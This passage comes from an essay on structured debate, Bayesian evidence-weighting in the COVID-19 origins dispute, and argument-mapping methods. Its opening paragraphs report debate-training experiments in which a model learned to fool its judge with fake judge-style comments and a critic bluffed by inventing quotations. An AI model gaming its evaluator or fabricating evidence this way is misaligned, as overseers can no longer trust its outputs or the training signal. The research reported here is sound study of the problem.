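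Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained tricks such as comments made to look as if they came from the judge. When the researchers trained the model to act as a critic too, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. A model trained with the true answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding the fall matters more than the slightly higher peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

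The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, it soon won almost every debate by sheer length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. In the 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, debaters did learn to manipulate the judge, on easier problems, most of which the model could already solve.

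Rebuttals helped in one setting, where the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the first debater reply made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals added nothing for Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters had not trained to win, but they may help once critics learn to bluff.

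In a further test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when that was its only task. Even in mathematics, persuading a weaker judge of the right answer was much harder than knowing it.

### End points that nobody can check

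In all of these experiments, the researchers had an answer key, and a debate could usually end at something the judge could check, such as a genuine quotation or a failing test case. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) gives a good reason to start with such tasks: if training on debates does not help there, it almost certainly will not help on fuzzier tasks. But success on tasks with an answer key may not carry over to contested questions.

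Parts of a contested question can also be narrowed to points a judge can check. In the dispute about the 92 possible early COVID-19 patients, Wilf could have narrowed Miller's claim to the blood tests, then to their date, and then to whether antibodies last that long. A judge can look up the first two points, and medical studies bear on the third. She would still have to decide how strongly such late tests count against early spread. That depends on how many infected people would have lost their antibodies, on the patients who weren't tested, and on whether doctors picked out the right records. The debaters could split each of these questions further, but the answers would still be estimates.

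The dispute about how likely a natural outbreak was to start in Wuhan ends the same way. A judge can check Wilf's population figures and arithmetic, but she cannot look up whether population is a better guide than the wildlife trade, the measure Miller prefers. That choice can change the estimate almost sevenfold.

Empirical arguments also differ from the prime-counting example, where one wrong part makes the total wrong. A case built on many pieces of evidence usually survives the loss of one, so an opponent can win at the end of a path even though the conclusion is true. Elasky and colleagues saw a similar problem in trial debates about mathematics. Models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so refuting a step did not show that the answer was wrong.

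Debaters can restore the structure by arguing about amounts. Suppose Alice says that four independent pieces of evidence each favour the market by at least 3 to 1, and so by at least 81 to 1 together. If the true total is lower than 81 to 1, at least one of the four must be weaker than she says, and Bob can attack that one. The dispute then narrows to whether that piece of evidence favours the market by at least 3 to 1. This is a much smaller question than where the virus came from, but no quotation or calculation settles it.

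Prover-estimator debate looks like a better fit, because it works with probabilities and allows for doubt about individual pieces of evidence. The stability requirement may not be a serious obstacle. Even a conclusion that rests on a single finding is stable by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, because it is exactly as doubtful as the finding. A case is unstable only if it needs many findings all to be right.

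The last round is a bigger problem because the guarantees treat the judge's answer there as the truth. If she can only give an opinion about how much a piece of evidence should count, the debaters will learn to predict her opinion. At best, the verdict will be what she would have concluded given time to consider every part of the argument. That would still be useful, since people often reach bad conclusions because they missed something. But any mistake she makes consistently will end up in the verdict, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

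Some knowledge is also hard to break into steps. Barnes and Christiano distinguish what people work out by reasoning from what they learn by seeing many examples. They think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they could not write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. A virologist who has studied hundreds of viral genomes might reasonably feel that one looks engineered. An opponent can attack the reasons she gives, but much of her confidence may come from experience that she cannot put into the debate. If she has a record on similar cases, the judge would learn more from it than from another round of argument.

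Elasky and colleagues hope critics can help with questions that have no answer key, for example by pointing out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment. They have not tested this, but the COVID-19 debate gives it some support. A judge could verify Miller's point about the software behind Deigin's "intermediate" virus samples without knowing exactly how much weight the samples deserve.

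Organisers could test how far a debate has narrowed a dispute by giving the points it ended on to several judges who have not spoken to each other. If one judge says a piece of evidence favours the market by 2 to 1 and another says 50 to 1, the debate has located the disagreement without resolving it. Close agreement would be more encouraging, though judges with the same training may make the same mistake.

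## Combining many pieces of evidence into one probability

People who agree on every checkable point in a dispute can still disagree about how much each point should count. After the COVID-19 debate, six people published their attempts to combine the points into an answer.

### The rule for several pieces of evidence

With one piece of evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. With several, the multiplication continues:

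final odds = starting odds × B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ

B₁ is the Bayes factor for the first piece of evidence, B₂ is the factor for the second piece given the first, and so on. People often forget to account for the earlier pieces and instead judge each piece as if it were the only one.

Even moderate factors soon multiply into very large odds. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, used four factors in favour of a laboratory leak: 2.3 for an outbreak in China, 20 for Wuhan within China, 27 for the pattern of early cases with no known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors. Their product is about 14,900 to 1. Errors multiply too, so an analyst who sets each of ten factors at twice its correct value ends up with odds 1,024 times too high.

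### How Rootclaim does it

Plenty of people recommend this kind of reasoning, but hardly anyone writes down a number for every step of a real controversy. Rootclaim does. Rootclaim's *Inside the Calculation* describes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. List the possible answers. No two can be true together, and the list should cover every reasonable possibility. (Where that is impossible, Rootclaim assumes it anyway, because the mathematics requires it.)
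2. Give each answer a starting probability from general statistics. If 0.05% of people have lung cancer and 5% have chronic bronchitis, to use Rootclaim's made-up figures, the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of bronchitis.
3. Collect the evidence and rate the source of each piece. A source's reliability is one minus the chance that it would make the report if the report were false. If a suspect provides his own alibi, the evidence is that he said he was at home, not that he was at home.
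4. Suppose that each answer in turn is true, and estimate how probable the evidence would then be.
5. Group the pieces of evidence that share a cause, so that the cause counts only once.
6. Multiply everything together.

Rootclaim says that if the inputs are right, the outputs are indisputable. This is true, but people rarely dispute the multiplication.

Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) compared four answers: ordinary infection from an animal, the accidental escape of an engineered virus, a natural virus that infected the researchers collecting it, and a bioweapon. The table covers the first two and leaves out two pieces of evidence that did not change their relative odds. The odds shown are the product of Rootclaim's rounded figures.

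| Evidence | Effect on the odds of an escape | Escape : animal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (0.7% against 78%) | | 1 : 111 |
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | × 20 | 1 : 5.6 |
| No obvious natural source nearby, but an early cluster at the market | ÷ 2 | 1 : 11 |
| The virus resembles two others in different parts | × 8 | 1 : 1.4 |
| The furin cleavage site | × 8 | 5.7 : 1 |
| Already well adapted to people | × 2 | 11 : 1 |
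| Lax procedures at the Wuhan institute | × 2 | 23 : 1 |
| The institute seemed to distance itself from the virus | × 2 | 46 : 1 |
| Official secrecy in China | × 1.5 | 69 : 1 |
| No whistleblower and no record of the virus | ÷ 2.4 | 29 : 1 |

Rootclaim's final probabilities were 89% for an escape and 3.2% for infection from an animal, with the rest divided between the other two answers.

The layout makes it easy to see how a disagreement would change the odds. A reader who thinks the two factors of 8 should each be 2 can put in those numbers and get odds below 2 to 1. It also shows how little weight Rootclaim gave to the market. Miller thought the early cases there were overwhelming evidence, but in the table they are only part of a factor of 2.

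### Six people, six answers

Astral Codex Ten put six calculations side by side, from the two debaters, the two judges, Alexander, and Daniel Filan, who had also watched the debate. The odds below are converted from a list in a reader's comment.

| Person | Odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a laboratory leak |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 for natural origin |
| Filan | 25 to 1 for natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 300 to 1 for natural origin |
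| Stansifer | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin |
| Miller | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural origin |

These are the estimates that span 23 orders of magnitude. Alexander says that the span falls to about 7 orders without Miller, and to a factor of 50 among the four people who were not debating. (The figures in the comment give closer to 6 orders and a factor of 80.)

Miller chose his number to mock the large ones Wilf had used in the debate, such as odds of 700 million to one for a leak. Wilf had cited those odds to show what the calculation would produce with no allowance for human error. According to Astral Codex Ten, Miller later persuaded Alexander that his own extreme odds had been "100% trolling". Wilf had asked Alexander to use his adjusted numbers in the comparison, but Miller had never worked out any. The gap of 23 orders of magnitude is therefore between Wilf's considered estimate and a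 number Miller gave as a joke.

Serious calculations still give very different odds of a lab leak. Levin's factors turn even starting odds of 100 to 1 against a leak into about 150 to 1 in favour. Stansifer's odds are 1,300 to 1 against, which differs from Levin's result by a factor of nearly 200,000. *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) contrasts Levin's calculation, and a similar one by Weissman, with a World Health Organization report that the post describes as favouring an animal origin without ruling out a leak.

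A factor of 50 is also enough to take someone from 80% sure of a leak down to 7%. The four neutral estimates look close together only because they all fall on the same side.

Both judges distrusted such calculations. Van Treuren thought that intuition still enters them through the choice of evidence and numbers, where it is harder to see. He accepted that Bayesian analysis must be the best method in principle, but he was unsure that it suits human minds and certain that he had made significant mistakes. Alexander's first attempt also contained errors. It gave natural origin a probability of 99.999%, and he planned to ignore it and keep his estimate of 90%.

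Still, he partly defends the method. If one person is 99% sure of a leak and another is 99% sure of natural origin, their odds differ by a factor of almost 10,000. Such disagreements are common, so Rootclaim's numbers may only show how far apart people already were. That is useful, but Rootclaim had hoped to bring people closer to agreement.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined one cause of extreme numbers in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very unlikely disasters. Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists had argued that the chance of its destroying the Earth was minute. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and that anyone deciding whether to switch on the machine also has to consider the chance that it is not:

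P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X means that the disaster occurs, and A means that the argument is sound. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its calculation contains a mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion and that one such argument in a thousand is unsound. The collider would probably be harmless even if the argument were unsound, so let the risk in that case be one in 10,000. The second half of the formula then comes to one in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. Improving their calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. A second argument that did not rely on the first would lower it much more.

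The same thing happens with less dramatic questions. Miller said that if the virus had come from a laboratory, the chance of its first appearing at the Huanan market was 1 in 10,000, because about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked there. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this reasoning is faulty, and that if it is, the true probability is 0.1:

0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0021

This is about 1 in 480, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If Miller had said one in a million, the answer would have been 1 in 500.

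Wilf also objected that 1 in 10,000 is not a Bayes factor by itself. Because a natural outbreak could have started elsewhere, the figure has to be compared with the chance that one would start at that market. Alexander put this chance at about 25%. Wilf first put it under 10% and later thought it was more likely under 3%.

The weight of this one fact therefore depends heavily on the assumptions used. If a natural outbreak was certain to start at the market, Miller's figure gives a factor of 10,000. With Alexander's 25%, the factor falls to 2,500. Allowing for faulty reasoning as above lowers it to about 120, and replacing 25% with Wilf's 3% lowers it to 14. Wilf also thought it overconfident to say that a leaked virus had less than a 1% chance of first appearing at such a busy market. Using 1% for that chance lowers the factor to 3. All these calculations are based on the premise that the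 first known patients were vendors at the market.

Published research contains errors of this kind too. According to Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the 2022 paper by Pekar and colleagues originally gave odds of 60 to 1 that the virus had entered people twice rather than once. Angus McCowan, a patent expert, found coding errors, and correcting them reduced the odds to 4.3 to 1. He also found a mistake in the logic. A single introduction counted as a success only if it produced two branches of the virus that met specific conditions on their size and differences, but two introductions did not have to meet the same conditions. Weissman compares this to asking how likely one burglary suspect is to drive a blue Toyota and how likely the other is to drive a car. Correcting this mistake reverses the paper's result in Weissman's *Bayesian Re-Analysis of the Phylogenetic Topology of Early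 SARS-CoV-2 Case Sequences* (2025), although he may not be comparing quite the same hypotheses as the original paper.

### Whether caution was penalised

Rootclaim tries to allow for mistakes by avoiding extreme factors. Wilf's example is a DNA test that would match only one innocent person in a billion. A match is much weaker evidence of guilt than a billion to one, because a laboratory mix-up or a planted sample is far more likely than a one-in-a-billion coincidence.

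Wilf thought this caution had cost him the debate. He could have argued that the furin site had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he gave it a factor of 20 to leave room for error. (Astral Codex Ten also gives the figure as 30.) Miller made no such allowance in his figure of 1 in 10,000 for the market. Without any adjustment, these two pieces of evidence would have favoured a leak by 100 to 1, but with only Wilf's number adjusted, they favour the market by 500 to 1.

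He is right about the arithmetic. Judges need to make the same allowance on both sides, because comparing an adjusted number with an unadjusted one does not compare the evidence. But the judges did not rely mainly on their numbers, and Miller's own analysis gave the furin site a factor of 50 in favour of a leak, which was more than Wilf had asked for.

It is hard to decide how much to adjust. Wilf suggests using the probability of the best explanation for how the argument could be wrong. Alexander could not think of a good explanation in the market case, and he asked whether he should move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. He divided his factor by four, because a natural outbreak might have started elsewhere in the city, and then by five, largely because Wilf disagreed so strongly. He called the second step a "blind outside view adjustment". It is hard to do much better,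 but another careful person could easily have divided by 50.

Too much caution also produces nonsense. Alexander imagines listing 100 things that might stop the sun from rising tomorrow, such as an asteroid or an alien attack. Someone too cautious to be more than 99% sure of avoiding each one would give the sunrise a probability of only 37%.

Strong evidence is also common in everyday life. The chance of winning a lottery might be one in 100 million, yet a winner who has cashed the cheque is right to believe that she won. The cheque and the letter from the lottery company must be evidence of at least 100 million to one. Alexander argues that such odds are rare in debates because a debate needs an intelligent person on the other side. If that person has seen the same evidence and doesn't find it overwhelming, there is a fair chance that whoever does has misread it. A fixed limit on Bayes factors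 would therefore be a mistake. The allowance for error should depend on how often similar reasoning has failed, and disagreement among informed people is one sign that the reasoning might be wrong.

Weissman thinks Rootclaim oversells a simplified version of a standard technique, but he agrees with Rootclaim about the market. In his calculation, Alexander's final odds of about 17 to 1 for natural origin depend on market evidence worth a factor of 2,200. Without that evidence, the odds become 130 to 1 for a leak. He lists six conditions that must hold for the market evidence to be that strong. One is that officials had good reasons for dropping some early patients from their reports, and another is that apparent traces of the virus in Italian wastewater from December 2019 were false. He argues that the factor cannot be larger than the odds that all six hold.

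This limit is too strict, because Ord and colleagues' formula multiplies the chance that a condition fails by the chance of seeing a cluster at the market anyway. If the virus had already reached Milan, the epidemic must have begun earlier than Miller thought, but that would not explain why the first known patients in Wuhan worked at one market. Suppose the odds that every condition holds are 100 to 1, and that a failure would produce such a cluster one time in ten. The limit is then about 1,000, not 100. That is still less than 2,200, so this weaker form of Weissman's criticism has some force.

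He openly describes having made the same sort of mistake. Based on the rest of the virus, he once estimated about a 1 in 1,500 chance that a natural virus would have the furin site's unusual genetic spelling. He later realised that the site had probably arrived as a single inserted block, and that for such blocks the chance was more like 1 in 50.

*An Inconvenient Probability v5.10* (Weissman, 2024) favours a leak and treats the starting odds as uncertain instead of choosing one number. A reader of an earlier version calculated that ruling out the most extreme starting odds would move the result from 300 to 1 to 1,000 to 1, according to a comment on Weissman's blog. So the way an analyst describes uncertainty can change the answer threefold. Alexander called the analysis excellent but left it out of his comparison because translating it into his own terms would have taken too long. Stansifer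 responded to it on his blog, but few other people are likely to check 25,000 words of argument and calculus, which weakens the claim that putting numbers on everything makes reasoning easier to inspect.

### Evidence that shares a cause

Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when one piece of evidence makes another more likely. In the earlier example about overnight rain, a wet pavement raised the probability of rain to 69%. Suppose the road is wet too. By itself, a wet road might also have a factor of 9, and multiplying again would give odds of 81 to 4, or 95%. But if the pavement is wet after a dry night, the council has probably washed the street, which would wet the road too. The wet road therefore adds almost no further evidence of rain once the wet pavement has been counted.

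In an example Alexander gives from the debate, an engineer might have had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the unusual furin site found in the virus, and a 1 in 20 chance of adding the amino acid proline in front of it. If these choices were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 200. But a scientist who makes one strange choice may be more likely to make another, perhaps because the experiment is meant to test strange sites. If half of those who chose the site would also add the proline, the chance of both is 1 in 20, and the evidence against engineering is ten times weaker.

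A long list of such features can give an absurd result even if every item is reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Miller's joke calculation multiplied about twenty stages.

Rootclaim handles dependence by judging each group of evidence assuming the earlier groups are already known. If witnesses saw a murder suspect at the scene and his fingerprints are on a weapon found there, Rootclaim first estimates how likely he was to be at the scene. It then estimates only how likely he was to touch the weapon, given that he was there.

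Another method is to add the shared cause to the hypothesis and count its improbability only once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that engineers at the laboratory wanted their virus to look natural, and that if they did, it would look just like a natural one. Its natural appearance can then favour natural origin by at most 10 to 1, however many natural-looking features someone lists. This method handles the problem well, but the 10% is still a guess.

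It also isn't always obvious when two factors overlap. Alexander and Miller argued about whether an analysis should have separate factors for how rarely pandemics start in laboratories, this one starting in Wuhan, and the chance of an escape from the institute there. Alexander was not sure he had avoided double-counting. A claim graph could record that two factors share a cause, but someone would have to notice it first.

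### Which coincidences to count

Halfway through the debate, Wilf pointed out that strong evidence should rarely exist on both sides, which led Alexander to lower some of his own numbers. If the market cluster had a 1 in 10,000 chance under a leak, and the furin site had a 1 in 10,000 chance under natural origin, then a 1 in 10,000 event happened whichever answer is true. An analyst who arrives at both numbers has more likely made a mistake.

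Some coincidences are bound to turn up, however, because there are so many places to look. If a virus has 50 independent features and each has a 1 in 50 chance of looking suspicious, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Someone who then reports only the suspicious feature makes chance look like evidence. This is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes.

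Both sides in the debate used evidence that might be open to this objection. Supporters of the market theory point to a photograph of a raccoon-dog stall at the market, which a virologist took in 2014 as an example of a place where a pandemic might start. Wilf replied that people had gone looking for the photograph afterwards, and that nobody knows what other photographs would have seemed just as prophetic if the outbreak had begun elsewhere. As for the evidence for a lab leak, Alexander was unsure whether the presence of a coronavirus laboratory in Wuhan deserved a penalty, but he thought the furin site did not, because people had suggested a leak before anyone noticed the site.

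When a colleague asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether Levin's paper should convince a sensible person, he answered in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) that he did not know. He thinks the two main difficulties are the choice of data and the many different stories that "lab leak" covers. An unaltered bat virus that escaped would not be expected to have a newly inserted furin site, while a virus made according to the DEFUSE proposal would. An analyst who picks the story that best fits the evidence should also lower its starting probability, since a more specific story is less likely to be true. Weissman partly deals with this by separating altered viruses from unaltered ones, and infection at the market from other natural routes.

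In the discussion below Gelman's post, Weissman explains why he changed his mind about one piece of evidence, the pattern of sites where laboratory enzymes can cut the virus's genes. He says only about 1 in 600 natural coronaviruses has a similar pattern. He left it out at first because there were too many other patterns that people could have found suspicious. After drafts of DEFUSE appeared, he decided they had described this pattern closely enough for it to count. Another commenter replied that related natural viruses have the same sites. The pattern could be strong evidence or none, depending on who is right, and the rule for combining evidence cannot settle that.

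Analysts could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a list of evidence before anyone assigns numbers. For each item, they could write down what finding would have favoured the other side. For instance, if early cases near the laboratory would have favoured a leak, their absence should count against a leak. This is harder after several years of argument, when everyone already knows which side each item favours.

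### Many analysts with the same data

Scientists disagree even when they have the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. The 29 teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs readily explained the differences.

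Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found that it did, some found the opposite, and many found no clear effect. The researchers recorded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

These teams had an easier job than anyone calculating how likely each origin of COVID-19 is, because they did not have to decide what counted as evidence and most of their numbers came from data instead of personal judgment. It is therefore unsurprising that the debate's followers disagreed by a factor of 50, and readers should not put much trust in one person's calculation until others have done it independently. Averaging several calculations would reduce the mistakes that differ from person to person but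 not the ones everyone shares, and the four neutral analysts may share some because they all watched the same debate.

AI could make experiments like these much cheaper. An organiser could have hundreds of AI analysts answer the same question while changing one thing at a time, such as the starting odds or how they group the evidence, to find out which choices matter most. Wide disagreement among the analysts would be a clear warning, but agreement would mean less because copies of one model probably share many of its mistakes. Rootclaim says its team now works full-time on teaching AI models its method.

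### A test for the method

Rootclaim cites its record as evidence that its method works. In an Israeli murder case, it concluded that the main suspect was probably innocent, and later DNA evidence seemed to support this. The first example on its list of successes is less convincing. Rootclaim blamed rebels for a chemical attack in Syria, while Western governments blame the Syrian government. Rootclaim says later evidence proved it right, but this evidence comes from a volunteer investigation with some connection to Rootclaim, and the governments have not changed their view.

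Alexander proposed a better test, in which Wilf would train five other people until he agreed they were as good at the method as he was. They would then work separately on difficult questions and see whether they reached similar answers. Wilf replied that this would not convince many people "outside people who think like Scott", although he had no better idea. Alexander answered that Wilf should want to know for himself. He compared Rootclaim with Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which became influential because Tetlock found many good forecasters and published evidence of their skill, instead of asking people to trust one of them.

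If the five disagreed widely, the method would have failed as a way of settling disputes, even if Wilf had a talent for it. They might also agree and all be wrong, since they would have learned from the same teacher, so the test should include some questions whose answers the organisers know and the analysts cannot look up. A second group of equally capable people should answer the same questions by ordinary judgment, because the method is worth the trouble only if it does better than they do. It would also help if the analysts handed in their lists of evidence before assigning any numbers, so that the organisers could then give everyone the same list and see how much disagreement remained.

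## Argument maps and structured analysis before language models

Rootclaim's calculation is a recent version of the old idea that people reason better about a complicated dispute if they have to write it down in a fixed form. Inventors of such forms have been much more eager to promote them than to test them.

### What the earlier methods ask people to do

In 1913 Wigmore, the legal scholar who praised cross-examination, published a method for charting the evidence in a trial. A lawyer numbers every fact and inference in the case and draws a symbol for each, such as a square for testimony or a circle for circumstantial evidence. Lines connect each item to whatever it tends to prove, and marks show how strongly the lawyer believes each item. The finished chart shows how one person got from the evidence to a conclusion, but the method has no rule for how confident that person ought to be.

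Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel designed issue-based information systems in 1970 for planners and committees, who often disagree about what the problem is. The user enters a question (should the city build a bypass?), the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. Any of these can raise a new question. The group gets a record of what it considered, which is useful when someone asks years later why the bypass was built where it was, but the system does not choose between the positions.

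On Kialo, a website that opened in 2017, members of the public build trees of short claims. Someone posts a thesis, and other people add pros and cons beneath it, each of which can have pros and cons of its own. Readers vote on how much each claim matters to the one above it, which gives a rough measure of what they found important.

Intelligence agencies adopted a stricter method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. It works roughly like this:

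1. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side.
2. She takes one piece of evidence at a time and rates how consistent it is with each explanation, from −2 to +2.
3. She removes evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart.
4. She adds up the negative ratings in each column and ignores the positive ones. The explanation with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.
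5. She checks whether the result would change if she had misread a few important items, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken reports that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this general kind.

### A small example

Suppose a laptop disappears from an office overnight, and either a burglar took it or a colleague borrowed it. A reasonable analyst might give the ratings below. The last column shows invented Bayes factors, where a number above 1 favours burglary.

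| Evidence | Burglar | Colleague | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera filmed a stranger in the building | +2 | 0 | 5 |
| Someone burgled two nearby offices that night | +2 | 0 | 5 |
| The desk drawers were open | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cash on the desk was still there | −2 | +1 | 1/10 |
| Nobody left a note | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The burglar's negative ratings add up to −2 and the colleague's to −1, so Heuer's method favours the colleague. Multiplying the Bayes factors gives 5 × 5 × 4 × 1/10 × 2 = 20. If the two explanations were equally likely to begin with, and the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 20 to 1 that it was a burglar.

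The three facts that point most clearly to a burglary add nothing to the total because the analyst rated them neutral for the colleague. If she had rated two of them −1 for him, his total would have been −3 and the method would have picked the burglar. Two analysts who see the case the same way can therefore get opposite answers because one is more willing to call a fact "inconsistent".

The method also has no step for estimating how likely each explanation is before weighing the evidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that its answers will differ from those of Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much likelier than others. They studied how analysts apply the method in practice, at a time when there was little evidence on whether structured techniques worked at all.

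### What happened when analysts used it

The analysts in that research were 50 British intelligence officers. Half had just trained in Heuer's method and had to use it. The others worked however they liked and did the training afterwards. Everyone read about a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also read how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which of the traits a detained person had. They then estimated the probability that this person belonged to each tribe.

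The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% without the method and 177% with it. The average error was 21 percentage points without the method and 26 with it, while picking numbers at random would have given an error of 33. With only 25 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the method does harm, but it also gives no sign that the method improves accuracy.

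The method did help people recognise which traits were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a measure of how useful each trait was, compared with 0.17 for the analysts who worked in their own way. But this did not carry over into their probability estimates. In the other group, analysts who rated the traits better also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while among those using the method there was almost no such link. Dhami and colleagues also found that analysts using the method were less likely to have taken the sizes of the tribes into account.

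Some simple arithmetic afterwards did much more good. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100% reduced the error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts as well brought the reduction to 61%. (Averaging random numbers reduces error by a similar amount, so the second step is weaker evidence of collective wisdom than it looks.)

Results on confirmation bias, which the method was meant to reduce, are also poor. In 2008, Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced the bias in non-analysts but had no effect on analysts, and in 2019 Whitesmith found no reduction.

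Supporters of the method can fairly object that the tribe problem was too tidy. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) notes that earlier tests used numerical evidence and assumed it was perfectly accurate, whereas real intelligence reports are vague and sometimes false. The problem also gave everyone a complete list of explanations, so it could not test whether the method helps people think of ones they would have missed, which may be the method's greatest strength. But it would be surprising if a scoring rule that fails on accurate numerical evidence did better on vague or unreliable evidence.

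### Argument maps in the classroom

Most research on argument mapping has measured students' reasoning. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz, in which one-semester university courses using argument maps at best raised critical thinking test scores by about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would put the average student from a mapping course ahead of about 73% of students from other courses.

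That is a good result for a university course, but it took months of practice. A test of critical thinking also does not measure whether mapping a real dispute helps the people in it get closer to the truth.

### Bayesian networks built by groups

The most impressive results come from BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), in which users build a Bayesian network, a diagram where arrows show what influences what and a table for each item gives the probabilities. Nicholson, Azad and colleagues (2020) explain in *BARD* that earlier software for this required a lot of training and did not let people build a network together. In BARD, a small group chooses the variables, draws the arrows, enters the probabilities and tries the network out on different scenarios. At each step, members work alone before seeing what the others did, and can then revise their work. The group finishes with a network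 and a written report.

Once the network exists, the software works out what each new piece of evidence implies, including in cases that people find confusing. In the earlier example, a wet pavement raised the probability of overnight rain from 20% to 69%. Suppose someone then learns that the council washed the street, which it does regardless of the weather. Washing always leaves the pavement wet, so it fully explains the water. The probability of rain should therefore fall back to 20%, but people tend not to lower it enough.

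The US intelligence community's research agency, which paid for BARD, planned to test it alongside three rival systems. So many of the unpaid volunteers dropped out that the agency stopped the experiment without any usable data. BARD's developers had expected this and ran their own trial with paid participants, which *Individuals vs. BARD* describes. Of the 256 people who started, 58 worked alone with Google's office software, after lessons in good reasoning and in pen-and-paper methods of calculating probabilities. The other 198 formed 25 teams that used BARD. Over five weeks, the participants worked on three problems. One tested for the confusion about rain and washing, and another for the mistake of counting evidence twice when it shares a cause.

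The average team beat the average individual by 1.6 standard deviations on the first problem, 2.2 on the second and 1.4 on the third. Even the smallest gap would put the average team ahead of about 92% of individuals. To check whether graders favoured BARD's neatly laid-out reports, the researchers disguised some reports from each group as the other's, and found no effect on the scores.

Some of the advantage may have come from working in a team, because no teams worked without BARD. Two earlier experiments by the same group help separate the causes. In one, people working alone with a version of BARD outperformed people with a word processor by 0.8 standard deviations. In the other, Bolger and colleagues let people revise their networks after seeing other people's, and the networks improved by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. But the researchers had selected the other people's networks in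 advance, and a real group might have offered worse ones.

A more serious limit is that the developers chose problems that were ideally suited to Bayesian networks, and the text of each problem supplied the probabilities. The trial is good evidence that a network helps people combine probabilities they already have, but in the dispute about COVID-19, people disagreed about the probabilities themselves.

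The tribe experiment also gave participants the numbers, but Heuer's method still did not help. The most likely reason for the different results is that BARD's software follows the rules of probability, whereas Heuer's method of adding up negative ratings does not. A structured method can make people more careful and still give them the wrong answer if its final step is unsound.

### The Diablo Canyon map

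All of these experiments used problems that fit on a few pages. The Society Library, a nonprofit, tried to map the entire public dispute over the future of Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Joyce, in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, reports that its researchers extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 sources, including seismic safety hearings, economic studies and activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, which averages about 80 minutes per entry. The researchers stopped when the grant ran out, before they had finished the map.

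The Library's maps show more than pros and cons. They have more than 20 kinds of link, such as "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable", and every entry has a history of its changes. The Diablo Canyon map is too large to fit on a screen.

Joyce, who runs the Library, says that a mediator has brought it in to help cities with ballot decisions, a senator has asked it which policy to pass, and more than 30 university students have learned its methods. This shows that some people want the work, but nobody seems to have measured whether people who consult such a map make better decisions than people who spend the same time reading ordinary reports.

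### Whether real arguments fit on a map

Scott Alexander thinks projects like this are doomed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, published in 2026, he says he has seen a dozen of them fail and always turns down their applications for grants. Joyce's essay is a reply to his. (Claude rewrote it in an imitation of his style.)

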